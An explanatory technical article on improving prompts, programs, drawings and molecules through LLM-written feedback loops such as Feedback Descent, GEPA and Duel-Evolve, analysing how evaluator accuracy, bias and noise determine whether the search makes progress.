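# Why optimising text with written feedback depends on the evaluator, and how models are trained to give reliable feedback

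## How text is improved with written feedback

Text optimisation with written feedback is a family of methods in which a language model repeatedly revises a text, guided by comments on earlier versions. The text, called an artifact, may be a prompt (the instructions given to another model), a computer program, the code that produces a drawing, or a string of symbols that represents a molecule. An evaluator, which can be a program, a simulator, a person or a language model, compares versions of the artifact, decides which is better and gives reasons. An editor, which is always a language model, uses these reasons to write the next version. The editor is not retrained during this process, so anything learned is stored in the artifact and the accumulated comments.

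The more common way to learn from an evaluator is reinforcement learning, which reduces each evaluation to a number, the reward, and adjusts a model's internal weights so that high rewards become more frequent. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* illustrates what the number leaves out with the example of a cake. The taster likes the shavings and the ganache, wants many more cherries, and writes down "4/5". From the score, the baker can learn only that this cake did better than one with a 3. A mark out of five carries at most about 2.3 bits of information, and a preference between two cakes carries at most one. A written remark asking for more cherries is longer, but its main advantage is that the baker knows what to change and can leave the ganache alone. Language models seem to benefit in the same way. Nie, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Importance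 of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, found that the models were especially good at improving a text when the feedback indicated which way to change it.

### The Feedback Descent loop

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) builds a simple procedure on this idea. Its running example is a drawing of a unicorn in SVG, a format in which lines of code describe the shapes in a picture. The method relies on the fact that current models can compare two pictures of a unicorn and explain their choice far more reliably than they can write good SVG code from scratch.

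A language model first writes a drawing, given only the request for a unicorn. That drawing becomes x\*, the best version so far. Each round then runs as follows.

1. The editor M receives the best drawing and the history R, which holds all earlier comments, and writes a new drawing: x_t = M(x\*, R). Its instructions are to deal with past criticism and keep what already works.
2. The evaluator E compares the new drawing with the best one and returns two things: E(x_t, x\*) = (p, r). The first, p, is the verdict, which is 1 if the new drawing is better and 0 if it is not. The second, r, is the explanation, a written account of why the winner won and what to improve.
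3. The program adds the new drawing and its explanation to the history, whatever the verdict.
4. The last step is the gate. If p = 1, the new drawing replaces x\*. If p = 0, the program drops it and x\* stays.

The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or once several rounds in a row bring no improvement.

Typical explanations for the unicorn are short and practical, such as "adjust the stroke width" or "make sure the legs are connected to the body". The third step matters because it lets the editor learn from a failed round, which it could hardly do if the method recorded only wins and losses. Suppose the editor connects the legs but shrinks the horn to a stub, and the evaluator prefers the old drawing. The gate rejects the new drawing, but the comment about the horn goes into the history, so on the next attempt the editor can connect the legs and leave the horn alone.

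The name refers to gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which uses calculus to find the direction of steepest improvement at each step. Lee and colleagues give a proof of fast convergence under idealised assumptions, but acknowledge that textual feedback is not a literal gradient and sometimes contradicts itself. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical of the comparison. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, they conclude from experiments that methods of this type often improve performance, but that the gradient analogy does not accurately explain how the methods behave.

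### Earlier methods

Feedback Descent had several forerunners, which differ in where the evaluation comes from. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model to write a draft, then criticise and revise it for up to four rounds. The last draft is usually the output, with no check to reject revisions that make it worse. Over seven tasks, this method raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average, but in mathematics GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The gain was small because the models could not find their own mistakes. For 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain grew to more than five points.

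A few weeks later, *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) described a way to improve prompts that judges each revision against known answers instead of relying on a model's judgement. It applies to classification tasks, such as spotting hate speech, for which there are examples with known answers. A program runs a prompt on a batch of these examples, collects the errors and asks a model what in the prompt could have caused them. The model's explanation is the "gradient". The program then asks the model to edit the prompt to fix the fault. This process produces many new prompts, and the program keeps those that score best against the known answers.

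*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to whole systems of linked models and tools, passing criticism of the final output backwards to each part. The evaluator changes with the task. For hard science questions, a model criticises the answer without seeing the correct one. For code, a model comments on the results of unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write. For prompts, known answers are used to decide whether a revision replaces the old version. For molecules, a model comments on scores from chemistry software.

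*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest rival to Feedback Descent on prompts. Its evaluator returns a score along with any text produced during scoring, such as a compiler's error message or a list of the documents that a search failed to retrieve. GEPA adds a new prompt to its pool only if the prompt scores higher than the one it was revised from on a small batch of examples. It picks the next prompt to revise from those that score highest on at least one example, even if another prompt is better overall, which keeps the search from getting stuck on a single line of improvement. Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, by about six percentage points on average, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

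Feedback Descent differs from earlier methods mainly in comparing versions head-to-head and keeping a long record of past feedback. TextGrad, in its basic form, revises the latest version using only comments on that version.

### Three evaluators

Lee and colleagues tested their loop on drawings, prompts and molecules, and each needed an evaluator of its own.

For drawings, the evaluator is GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model that can process images. It receives two pictures and a rubric for one of five styles, such as ink wash or stained glass, and returns a verdict with a short explanation. The rubrics are specific; the one for anatomical realism, for example, specifies a neck about one and a half times as long as the head and penalises a horn anywhere except the centre of the frontal bone. Models in this role can favour a picture because of its position in the pair, so the program presents each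 pair in both orders and accepts a verdict only if it is the same both times. After three failed attempts, it discards the comparison.

The prompts came from the four tasks in the GEPA experiments: answering questions from several documents, checking claims, following precise instructions, and using an outside model without revealing private details. Prompts are judged by their performance on examples, mostly against known answers. Because these results don't explain why one prompt did better than another, the program sorts the examples by which of two prompts succeeded on them, and a model proposes about 20 hypotheses for each group about what sets it apart. The model then labels every example according to whether each hypothesis fits, and a statistical test removes the hypotheses that don't match a real difference between the groups. The remaining hypotheses become the explanation, which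 is still a model's guess but has been checked against the data.

The molecule experiments use docking software, which simulates how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. The score is the predicted binding strength minus a penalty of 10 × (1 − QED), where QED is a standard measure, from 0 to 1, of how much a molecule resembles a usable drug. On one of the six target proteins, metoprolol, a common heart medicine, has a docking result of −7.1 (more negative means tighter binding) and a QED of 0.714, so it scores 7.1 − 2.86, or about 4.24. Stanford AI Lab compares it with another molecule that binds a little less tightly, at −6.8, but has a QED of 0.824 and so scores higher, at 5.04. An editor given only these two scores could conclude only that the second molecule is better. The explanation lists computed properties for each molecule, which show that the second lacks a basic amine, the chemical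 group with which metoprolol binds to the protein. The obvious next step is to add one. Software, rather than a critic, produces this feedback. The molecule experiments also differ from the basic loop in that the editor works from the ten best molecules so far instead of only the best one.

Of the three evaluators, only the one for drawings relies entirely on a model's opinion. The privacy task in the prompt experiments is a partial exception, because a language model scores both the quality of a reply and the leakage of private details. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) devised that task in *PAPILLON*. They compared the quality scores with crowd workers' choices on 50 pairs of replies and found agreement of 65% to 71%.

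### What the loop achieved

In the drawing experiments, the loop ran for five rounds and was compared with a baseline that received the rubric and produced one best design. Runs that started from plain drawings won every comparison in 19 of 20 combinations of subject and style. Runs that started from the best drawings the model could make using the rubric won between 50% and 100% of comparisons. The same kind of judge both guided the search and measured its success, so the win rates are good evidence that the loop can satisfy such a judge, but much weaker evidence that people would like the drawings better.

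The prompt results are more even. Lee and colleagues claim in the preprint abstract of *Feedback Descent* that their method outperforms GEPA, but in the conference abstract they claim only that it matches GEPA. The results support the weaker claim, since Feedback Descent scored higher in four of the eight pairings of task and model. Its worst result against GEPA was on the privacy task with GPT-4.1 mini, where it scored 85.66 to GEPA's 94.47.

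The main result came from optimising molecules, where the loop started from three very simple compounds and ran for 1,000 steps on each of six proteins. The comparison below includes REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method made for molecule design, and the best of the 260,155 molecules in DOCKSTRING, a public database of docking results.

| Protein | Feedback Descent | Best database molecule | REINVENT | TextGrad |
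|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADRB1 | 10.623 | 11.330 | 9.867 | 8.531 |
| PGR | 9.615 | 9.742 | 8.604 | 8.057 |
| PPARA | 9.919 | 9.907 | 8.735 | 7.953 |
| PPARG | 10.187 | 9.529 | 9.054 | 7.256 |
| CDK2 | 9.803 | 9.534 | 8.695 | 8.174 |
| F2 | 9.300 | 9.311 | 8.441 | 7.357 |
| Average | 9.908 | 9.892 | 8.899 | 7.888 |

The average lead over the best database molecules, 9.908 against 9.892, is too small to mean much, and it comes from three of the six proteins. Still, matching the best of a quarter of a million compounds is a considerable feat for a general-purpose language model that edits strings of text. The gap to TextGrad, at 7.888, is large. Lee and colleagues attribute it to TextGrad revising from the latest molecule alone, which did not work well over a thousand rounds. The original TextGrad experiments on molecules stopped after ten. Lee and colleagues also ran their loop with shuffled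 explanations and with none, and both versions did much worse on average. All these scores are software predictions of binding rather than laboratory measurements.

### What makes an evaluator strong

Lee and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that their method "relies on strong evaluators, which may be scarce in some domains", and they regard training models to give reliable feedback as a prerequisite for harder tasks. They do not define "strong". Because an evaluator returns both a verdict and an explanation, a workable definition is that its verdicts are right often enough, and its explanations useful enough, for the loop to keep making real progress.

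An evaluator's verdicts and explanations can differ in quality. An answer key gives excellent verdicts but no explanations, which is why the prompt experiments had to generate and test hypotheses. A language model may do the reverse, pointing out a real fault in the unicorn's legs while choosing the wrong drawing. A model acting as a judge gives verdicts or scores, while one acting as a critic writes explanations for an editor to act on. A feedback model is one trained for either role or both. In the loop, the verdict at the gate determines which version is kept, and the explanation shapes what the editor tries next.

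## How evaluator errors slow, stop or misdirect the search

An evaluator can be wrong in its explanation, its verdict or both. A poor explanation makes the editor try the wrong changes, but a working gate discards them, so the error mainly slows the search. A wrong verdict can do more lasting harm because it can let a worse artifact replace a good one, and every later round then starts from the worse one.

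### Errors in the explanation

Lee and colleagues give a mathematical account of how explanations speed up the search. They treat an artifact as a point z in a space of features, such as the length of a unicorn's horn or the width of a line, and its true quality as a smooth function r(z). At every point, r has a gradient, ∇r(z), which points in the direction where quality rises fastest and is longer where the rise is steeper. A perfect explanation would give the editor exactly this direction. Their Proposition 1 assumes something weaker, a suggested direction v_t with two properties:

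- On average, v_t equals α∇r(z_t), where α is a positive number that measures how much useful signal gets through.
- Around that average, v_t varies at random, and the average squared size of the variation is at most σ² times the squared length of the gradient. So σ measures the noise relative to the gradient.

In each round the editor moves from z_t to z_t + ηv_t, where η is the step size. The shortfall is the gap between the quality of the current artifact and that of the best one, z\*. With a suitable step size, the expected shortfall after each round is at most the old one multiplied by

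1 − (μ/L) · α²/(α² + σ²).

Here L limits how abruptly the slope can change, and μ sets how steep it must be while the artifact is still short of the best. It follows that the number of rounds needed to bring the shortfall down to ε is proportional to

(L/μ) · (1 + σ²/α²) · log(1/ε).

The quality of the explanations affects only the middle factor. If α = 1 and σ = 0.5, the explanations are right on average and moderately noisy, and the search needs 1.25 times as many rounds as with perfect ones. If α = 0.2 and σ = 1, the noise is five times as large as the signal, and the search needs 26 times as many rounds. When L/μ is 10, the formula gives 44 rounds to remove 99% of the shortfall with perfect explanations, 56 with the moderately noisy ones and about 1,200 with the poor ones. In this model, bad explanations slow the search but never stop it as long as α is above zero, because the factor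 is then finite.

The result rests on strong assumptions, and Lee and colleagues offer it as motivation rather than as a guarantee for text. They assume that quality has no local maxima where every small change makes the artifact worse although a much better version exists. They also assume that the editor uses the right step size, which depends on α and σ, and that it takes every step, so there is no gate. The most important assumptions about the evaluator are that its explanations have no systematic bias and that their noise fades as the artifact approaches the best version.

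Systematic bias changes where the search ends up. Suppose that only the length of the horn, z, matters and that quality is r(z) = −½(z − z\*)², where z\* is the best length. The gradient is z\* − z, which leads to z\* from any starting length. If every suggestion has a constant bias c, the direction becomes (z\* − z) + c = (z\* + c) − z. This is the gradient for a problem whose best length is z\* + c, so the search settles there however long it runs.

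Suppose the best horn length is 30, the evaluator's target is 5 too long, the starting length is 10, and the editor makes half of each suggested change. The horn grows to 22.5, 28.75, 31.9 and 33.4, and approaches 35. The second round produces the best drawing, and each later round moves the length further from 30. A gate with correct verdicts would reject 31.9 because it is further from 30 than 28.75 is, so the loop would stall near the best length. But if the verdicts come from the same evaluator, with the same bias, the gate will approve every step towards 35.

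Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, proved a general version of this for gradient descent. A bias that stays smaller than the gradient and shrinks with it only slows the search, but a bias of fixed size leaves an error that no step size can remove. In one of their examples, the search moves away from the optimum forever because the true slope pulls it back with strength 1 while a constant bias pushes it away with strength 2.

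Their analysis shows that the search still converges when feedback names only the worst faults, which is a common kind of incomplete feedback. Such feedback is also biased, because it leaves out everything else, but the bias shrinks as the faults do. If each explanation covers only the k largest of the gradient's d components, the bound on the number of rounds grows by a factor of d/k. For a drawing with 20 features and comments on the worst four, the bound is five times as high.

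Noise that doesn't fade near the optimum is less serious than bias, but it still leaves an error. In Proposition 1, an almost perfect drawing has a gradient close to zero, so the explanations must be almost free of noise. A critic told to suggest an improvement every time may not meet this condition, because it has to find something to criticise even when little is wrong. If the noise stays constant in the horn example, the length wanders around the best value. The average squared error settles at a third of the variance of the noise when the editor makes half of each suggested change, and at a nineteenth when it makes a tenth. Smaller edits therefore reduce the effect of noise but take more rounds. Averaging over many comments also reduces it, but neither method corrects a constant bias.

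### What the search would cost without explanations

The value of an imperfect explanation depends on how well the search could do with verdicts alone. Lee and colleagues write that methods without directional information slow down exponentially as the search space grows, but their proofs cover only grid search, which tests evenly spaced points, and best-of-N sampling, which draws N artifacts at random and keeps the best. For best-of-N, the expected shortfall falls no faster than N^(−2/d), where d is the number of features. At that rate, halving the shortfall takes 2^(d/2) times as many samples, which is 32 times with 10 features, about 1,000 times with 20 and about a million times with 40.

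Neither method uses its earlier attempts to decide what to try next. A loop that keeps its best version and tries variations on it does use them, even if it receives only verdicts. In known results for this kind of local search, the number of attempts needed grows polynomially, with d or a fixed power of d, which is far slower than exponential growth.

Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, analysed a method that picks a random direction, measures quality at two nearby points along it, and moves according to the difference. It usually needs at most n times as many iterations as ordinary gradient descent, where n is the number of variables. Lee and colleagues cite the journal version, Nesterov and Spokoiny's *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (2017), in support of an exponential slowdown, but it contains the same factor of n. The slowdown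 is greater for functions with sharp corners. Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, showed that a deterministic search using exact values needs close to n² evaluations in the worst case, which is still polynomial, while one that also receives gradients needs about n. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro found the proof, and a version of it has been checked by computer.

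A gate receives only a judgement of which of two versions is better, which carries less information than a value. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) proves that noisy comparisons are still enough to optimise functions with a single, well-rounded optimum, and that the number of comparisons needed is again polynomial. If the comparisons stay equally reliable when the two options are close, the error shrinks very quickly. If they become less reliable near ties, as in a standard model of human judgement, the error can fall no faster than √(n/T), where n is the number of variables and T is the number of comparisons, so halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons.

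The method closest to the loop comes from *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues, 2026). It makes a small random change, gets one comparison, and keeps or discards the change. If each comparison is right with probability ½ + p, the method needs on the order of k/(p²ε²) comparisons to reach a point where the slope is no steeper than ε. Because p is squared, the search needs 81 times as many comparisons when accuracy falls from 95% to 55%.

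The k in this formula is the number of independent directions that affect quality, which can be far smaller than the number of variables. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues give the example of RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters but an effective dimension of 207 for the task of recognising paraphrases. An SVG file with thousands of characters may likewise have only a few dozen features that matter to a viewer.

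These theorems cover smooth functions of continuous variables, which don't describe text, but Proposition 1 makes the same simplification. Under that simplification, explanations make a search much faster, but they don't make an impossible search possible. Even the speed-up depends on how much each explanation covers. In their appendix, Lee and colleagues consider explanations that each reveal the right change for one randomly chosen feature. Then α = 1 and σ² = d − 1, so the factor 1 + σ²/α² equals d, the same penalty that Nesterov found for searching without a gradient. A factor of 20 still matters in practice, because it can mean running 1,000 docking simulations instead of 20,000.

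### Errors in the verdict

The theorem of El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues, in which any accuracy above 50% is enough for the search to succeed eventually, is too optimistic for text. On a smooth slope, a tiny random change is about as likely to help as to hurt, because every step uphill has an equal step downhill. Rewriting a good prompt or program is usually more likely to hurt, since there are many more ways to spoil it than to improve it.

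A short calculation shows why the odds matter. Let b be the share of the editor's proposals that are real improvements, and let a be the probability that a verdict is right. Assume that every improvement adds an amount g to the quality and every harmful change subtracts the same amount. In an average round, correctly accepted improvements add b·a·g, and wrongly accepted changes subtract (1 − b)(1 − a)·g. The difference simplifies to

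(a + b − 1) · g,

so the loop advances only if a is greater than 1 − b. If half of the proposals are improvements, any accuracy above 50% will do, in line with the theorem. If only one in ten is an improvement, the verdicts must be right more than 90% of the time. The results over 100 rounds in that case, with g = 1, are as follows.

| Accuracy of verdicts | Improvements accepted | Harmful changes accepted | Net change in quality |
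|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 18 | −10 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 4.5 | +5 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | +10 |

Suppose 10 of 100 proposed changes are improvements and 90 are harmful. With an evaluator that is 80% accurate, 69% of the accepted changes are harmful, because the evaluator has far more chances to accept a bad change than a good one. At 95% accuracy, 68% of the accepted changes are helpful. Even the 80% evaluator is much better than none, because without one all 90 harmful changes would be accepted along with the 10 improvements.

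The threshold changes if gains and losses differ in size. With b at 10%, if a typical harmful change hurts the text twice as much as a typical improvement helps it, the required accuracy rises from 90% to about 95%. If it hurts the text half as much, about 82% is enough.

Overall accuracy can also be a misleading measure of a gate. With the same editor, an evaluator that always chose the old version would be right 90% of the time, but the loop would never move. Another evaluator might miss half of the improvements but let through only 2% of the harmful changes. Its accuracy would be about 93%, but over 100 rounds the loop would gain five improvements and accept about two harmful changes. A gate should favour the old version when the evidence is unclear, because a wrongly accepted change lowers the quality of the artifact, while a missed improvement wastes a round.

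Stanford AI Lab describes informative feedback in text as the only requirement for using the loop. This is fair when software computes the score itself, as in the molecule experiments, because the gate then makes no mistakes about the score. If the verdicts are a model's opinion, they must also be accurate, and how accurate depends on how often the editor succeeds.

### Why the requirement tightens

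As the artifact improves, fewer faults remain to fix, so b tends to fall and the verdicts need to be more accurate. In a simple model, a drawing has 20 features, each either right or wrong, and an editor switches one at random in each round. When ten features are wrong, half of the proposals are improvements, and an evaluator with 80% accuracy produces rapid progress. When four are wrong, b is 20%, which equals 1 − a, so gains and losses cancel out.

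From then on the drawing fluctuates around that level. It doesn't collapse, because each new fault makes the next improvement easier to find. In the long run each feature is right 80% of the time, the same as the accuracy of the verdicts, and all 20 are right in only about 1% of rounds. With 95% accuracy, the drawing fluctuates around one wrong feature, and all 20 are right in about 36% of rounds. The loop can't return its best drawing at the end, because identifying that drawing would require accurate verdicts.

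Better explanations raise b, which lowers the accuracy needed. Suppose they make the editor nine times as likely to switch any given wrong feature as any given right one. With two of the 20 features wrong, the share of proposals that are improvements rises from 10% to 50%, and the required accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. In the long run, even with verdicts only 80% accurate, the drawing has all 20 features right in nearly half of the rounds. This is better than random edits achieve with 95% accuracy, so in this model good explanations make up for less accurate verdicts.

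Researchers have proved related results for evolutionary algorithms, which improve solutions through random changes and selection. In one standard test case, a simple algorithm tries to turn every bit in a string of n zeros and ones into a one. It flips bits at random and keeps the new string if it scores no worse. *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes* (2017) shows that the running time stays polynomial only if the probability that noise disturbs an evaluation is at most of order (log n)/n, so longer strings need less noisy evaluations. This fits the calculation above, because when one wrong bit remains, only about one flip in n improves the string.

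The tolerance is even lower when a single mistake can undo a lot of progress. In another test problem, the score is the number of ones before the first zero, so one wrong bit near the start loses almost all of the score. For this problem, *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (2018) puts the limit at about (log n)/n². Computer programs can be similarly fragile, since one bad line may stop everything else from working.

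The evaluator's verdicts may also become less accurate late in the search, when accuracy matters more, because successive versions of a polished text can be hard to tell apart. Each mistake between nearly equal versions does little harm, but the mistakes take time to overcome. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues analyse this case with an evaluator that also reports its confidence. Their method repeats each comparison several times and adds up the answers, weighted by confidence. It still succeeds, but the number of comparisons grows with k²/ε⁴ instead of k/ε². Halving the target slope ε therefore multiplies the number of comparisons by 16 rather than four.

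### Judging twice with the order swapped

Asking for each verdict twice is an easy way to make verdicts more accurate. In the drawing experiments, Lee and colleagues showed the judge each pair of pictures in both orders and accepted only consistent verdicts, allowing up to three attempts. They did this to counter position bias, the tendency to favour a picture because it comes first or second, but the procedure also removes some random errors.

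Suppose that a judge is right 80% of the time and that its errors in the two orders are independent. Both verdicts are right in 64% of cases, both are wrong in 4%, and they disagree in the other 32%. When the verdicts agree, they are therefore right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). This is above the 90% threshold for an editor with one good proposal in ten. With up to three attempts per pair, 100 rounds produce about nine accepted improvements and five harmful changes, a net gain of four instead of a loss of ten. Each round takes an average of nearly three calls to the judge instead of one.

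How much it helps to judge each pair in both orders and keep only the consistent verdicts depends on where the errors come from. Suppose a judge picks whichever drawing comes first in 40% of pairs and judges the rest correctly. In a single random order, it is right 80% of the time. Swapping the order reveals every position-driven verdict as inconsistent, so all the verdicts that remain are right. At the other extreme, a judge might be wrong in 20% of pairs because it prefers busy drawings to good ones. It makes the same mistakes in both orders, so its accuracy stays at 80%. If three quarters of the errors come from this kind of bias and the rest are random, swapping raises accuracy only to about 83%, short of the 90% needed.

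Tests of real judges suggest that shared errors are common. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests small models that return a decision and a probability but no explanation. All of them had a position bias. Averaging over the two orders removed it but changed accuracy by only −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a relatively strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, reversed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed, so swapping the order can still reveal unreliable verdicts. But repeated votes from the same model shared so many errors that adding more votes barely improved accuracy. Correcting these shared errors requires an evaluator with different weaknesses, such as a program, a person or a differently trained model.

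## Can an untrained language model supply the verdicts?

A loop needs verdicts that are accurate enough for its editor, but the model that gives them may not need to be trained to judge the task. General-purpose language models can already compare two texts, and several research groups have used one to give verdicts without this training. Researchers call such a model frozen because its weights stay the same.

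### A frozen judge at the gate

The broadest test is a July 2026 study that put a frozen judge, called a pairwise validator, into GEPA and two systems that improve programs, ADRS and ShinkaEvolve. The motive was cost, since a reliable score needs expert knowledge and labelled examples, which can be as expensive as the task itself. GEPA's own gate compares scores on a few labelled examples. The study's judge instead compares the outputs of a new prompt and its parent, the prompt it revises, on three examples. It picks a winner for each example, and the majority decides.

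The experiments covered six variants. In the simplest, Direct, the judge sees only the outputs. Two few-shot variants add sample cases, one with their scores and one without. Adaptive Focus adds a rubric for the task and rotates what the judge should focus on. These four use GEPA's usual method of choosing which prompt to revise next, which relies on labelled validation examples. In the last two, Plain Elo and Soft Elo, the verdicts also determine which prompt to revise next.

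Elo ratings come from chess, where they turn the results of many games into one number per player. Here the players are prompts. Before a match, the ratings R give the result that a prompt should expect:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_own)/400))

After the match, the rating moves according to how far the actual result S, the share of verdicts won, differs from E:

new R_own = R_own + k · c · (S − E)

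The step size k is 64 in Plain Elo and 32 in Soft Elo. The weight c is always 1 in Plain Elo, while in Soft Elo it lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how confident the model doing the task was in its own output. Suppose a new prompt rated 1500 is compared with its parent, rated 1520, and wins two of three verdicts. Its expected score was 0.471 and its actual score is 0.667, so Plain Elo raises its rating by 12.5 points. Soft Elo with c = 0.5 raises it by about 3. Each new prompt is compared with its parent and three random earlier prompts. The program then draws the next parent at random, favouring higher ratings. A lead of 100 points makes a prompt about 1.65 times as likely to be drawn.

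The study ran five model configurations on the four prompt tasks that Lee and colleagues also used, which gives 20 comparisons with ordinary GEPA. In each comparison, at least one of the six variants scored higher. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if all seven methods were equally good, the best of the six variants would still beat ordinary GEPA by chance in about 17 of the 20 comparisons, so it is fairer to count each variant separately.

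| Variant | Better than GEPA | Equal | Worse | Average difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11 | 1 | 8 | +0.2 |
| Few-shot, without scores | 8 | 0 | 12 | −1.2 |
| Few-shot, with scores | 13 | 1 | 6 | +3.1 |
| Adaptive Focus | 17 | 0 | 3 | +3.2 |
| Plain Elo | 11 | 2 | 7 | +0.7 |
| Soft Elo | 12 | 1 | 7 | +0.6 |

Luck would rarely produce results like Adaptive Focus's. The other variants without scores perform about as well as GEPA. Single results are unreliable because the test sets have only 30 to 50 examples. Three runs of Soft Elo on the same question-answering task scored 57.6, 61.2 and 68.4.

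Matching the gate would be a good result for a judge that needs no labels, but the gate is weak because it compares prompts on only three labelled examples. If one prompt solves 60% of problems and another 50%, and their successes are independent, the better prompt scores higher on three examples only 44% of the time, and the worse one scores higher 25% of the time. A frozen judge can therefore match this gate without being very accurate.

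### How much the loop still relies on labels

The loop also still uses labels elsewhere. The study changed only how the loop accepts prompts and chooses parents, so the editor still reads the scores and scoring feedback that Agrawal and colleagues built into GEPA. The reported results, including those for Soft Elo, come from the prompt that did best on a labelled validation set of 12 to 30 examples, so this final selection can still reject a bad prompt that the judge accepted.

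The study does not make clear whether the judge replaces GEPA's score at the gate or is used in addition to it. The appendix places the judge after GEPA's check, and a diagram shows a new prompt advancing only if its score improved and the judge accepted it. But a worked example of the overhead has the judge deciding in all 350 rounds, which would not happen if the score had already removed some prompts. If both checks apply, the experiments show that a frozen judge is useful as a second check, not as a substitute for labels. Using the judge takes about 1.7 times as many model calls as ordinary GEPA, or 2.4 times with Elo ratings.

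In most of these runs, the same model did the task and judged the results. To test whether this mattered, the authors kept Qwen3-8B for the task and changed the judge. Adaptive Focus beat GEPA on three of the four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, and on two with Gemma-4. On PUPA, the privacy task, all six variants scored below GEPA when Gemma-4 was the judge, the best reaching 60.1 against GEPA's 62.1. That gap is smaller than the effect of one example in a test set of 30, but the authors take it as a sign that this judge struggles with the task.

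They list four situations in which a frozen judge may bring no measurable gain:

- The ordinary method is already close to the best that the model can do.
- The test set is so small that one problem changes the result.
- The model doing the task lacks the ability to improve.
- The judge can't assess this type of task reliably.

The code experiments are a cleaner test, because one variant used no score to accept programs or choose parents. It beat the ordinary system, which has the full evaluator, in only four of ten comparisons. On a transaction-scheduling task, it finished 7% behind with one judge and 14% behind with the other, and the ordinary system stayed ahead of every variant. The most successful variant kept the full evaluator for choosing parents and added the judge to decide which programs to accept. It had the best score in five of the ten comparisons, and on a circle-packing task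 it raised the total radius from between 1.79 and 2.05 to about 2.25. A frozen judge thus seems able to compete with a score from three examples, but it usually does worse than a program that measures the goal directly.

The same experiments support pairwise comparison. When the judge scored each program on its own instead of comparing two, the results were worse in eight of ten cases and better in one. In the circle task on ShinkaEvolve, single scores led to a total radius of 1.12, compared with 1.88 for pairwise comparison.

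### Pooling verdicts in Duel-Evolve

A simple gate uses each verdict once and then discards it. *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps every verdict and uses all of them to estimate how good each candidate is. The method improves the answer to a single problem, and the same model writes and judges the answers.

The estimates come from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each candidate has a hidden quality, and that the wider the gap in quality between two candidates, the more likely the better one is to win. The Bayesian version used here gives each candidate a best estimate of its quality and a margin of uncertainty, so a candidate that has won its only comparison doesn't automatically outrank one that has won nine out of ten.

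The method uses this uncertainty to decide which answers to compare next. For each answer, it draws a random value from the range that is plausible given the answer's record, then pairs the answers with the highest values. Suppose answer A has an estimated quality of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.2, B has 1.5 with an error of 1.0, and C has 0 with an error of 0.2. B's value is higher than A's in about 31% of draws, while C's almost never is. The method therefore mostly has the judge compare A with B, because the result could change the ranking.

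This adapts a method that Wu and Liu (2016) introduced in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*. They proved that with K options and T comparisons, the total loss from comparing the wrong options grows no faster than K² log T, so the average loss per comparison shrinks as T grows. The proof covers a fixed set of options, whereas Duel-Evolve keeps adding new ones. It also assumes that no two options are exactly tied, as the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) points out.

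In each round of Duel-Evolve, the program updates its estimates of the answers' quality, the judge compares a batch of pairs, and the model writes new answers after reading several good earlier ones with their estimated quality. As in the drawing experiments, a verdict counts only if it stays the same when the two answers swap order. The program also stops using answers that are almost certainly not the best.

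On 150 multiple-choice mathematics problems, a four-billion-parameter model improved from 57% correct to 90% in ten rounds and eventually reached 94%. This was at least 20 percentage points above the next-best method. On 99 programming problems, a larger model reached 37.4%. Karlekar and colleagues report that this was more than 12 points above Feedback Descent and GEPA, while the conference abstract of *Duel-Evolve* gives the lead as more than 11.

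The mathematics result is the strongest evidence that a frozen judge can be enough, because no correct answers entered the search and the judge was the same small model that had started at 57%. However, the methods were not compared on equal terms. Duel-Evolve writes 12 new answers per round in mathematics and 40 in programming, while the basic Feedback Descent loop writes one. GEPA searched for a single prompt that works on all the mathematics problems, rather than the best answer to each. In programming, all the round-based methods also received the results of one to four public tests per problem, so that search also used outside checks.

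### How accurate the judges are

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies Double Thompson Sampling to prompts. A model answers the same questions with two different prompts, and a judge decides which answers are better. The method ranks prompts by how many others they beat more than half the time, and regularly replaces the lowest-ranked prompts with variations on the best. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, this was the best method without labels on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. The paper also measures how often the judge is right.

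One exception is a task about recognising geometric shapes. When two prompts gave different answers on this task, the judge picked the right one only 59% of the time, compared with 89% on a task about tracking objects and 85% on one about working out who is lying. In a separate test, the program had to find the best of 20 fixed prompts. With a perfect judge, it found the best prompt by the fourth round. With the real judge, the prompt it chose ranked about second on the other two tasks, but stayed between sixth and eighth on shapes however many rounds it ran.

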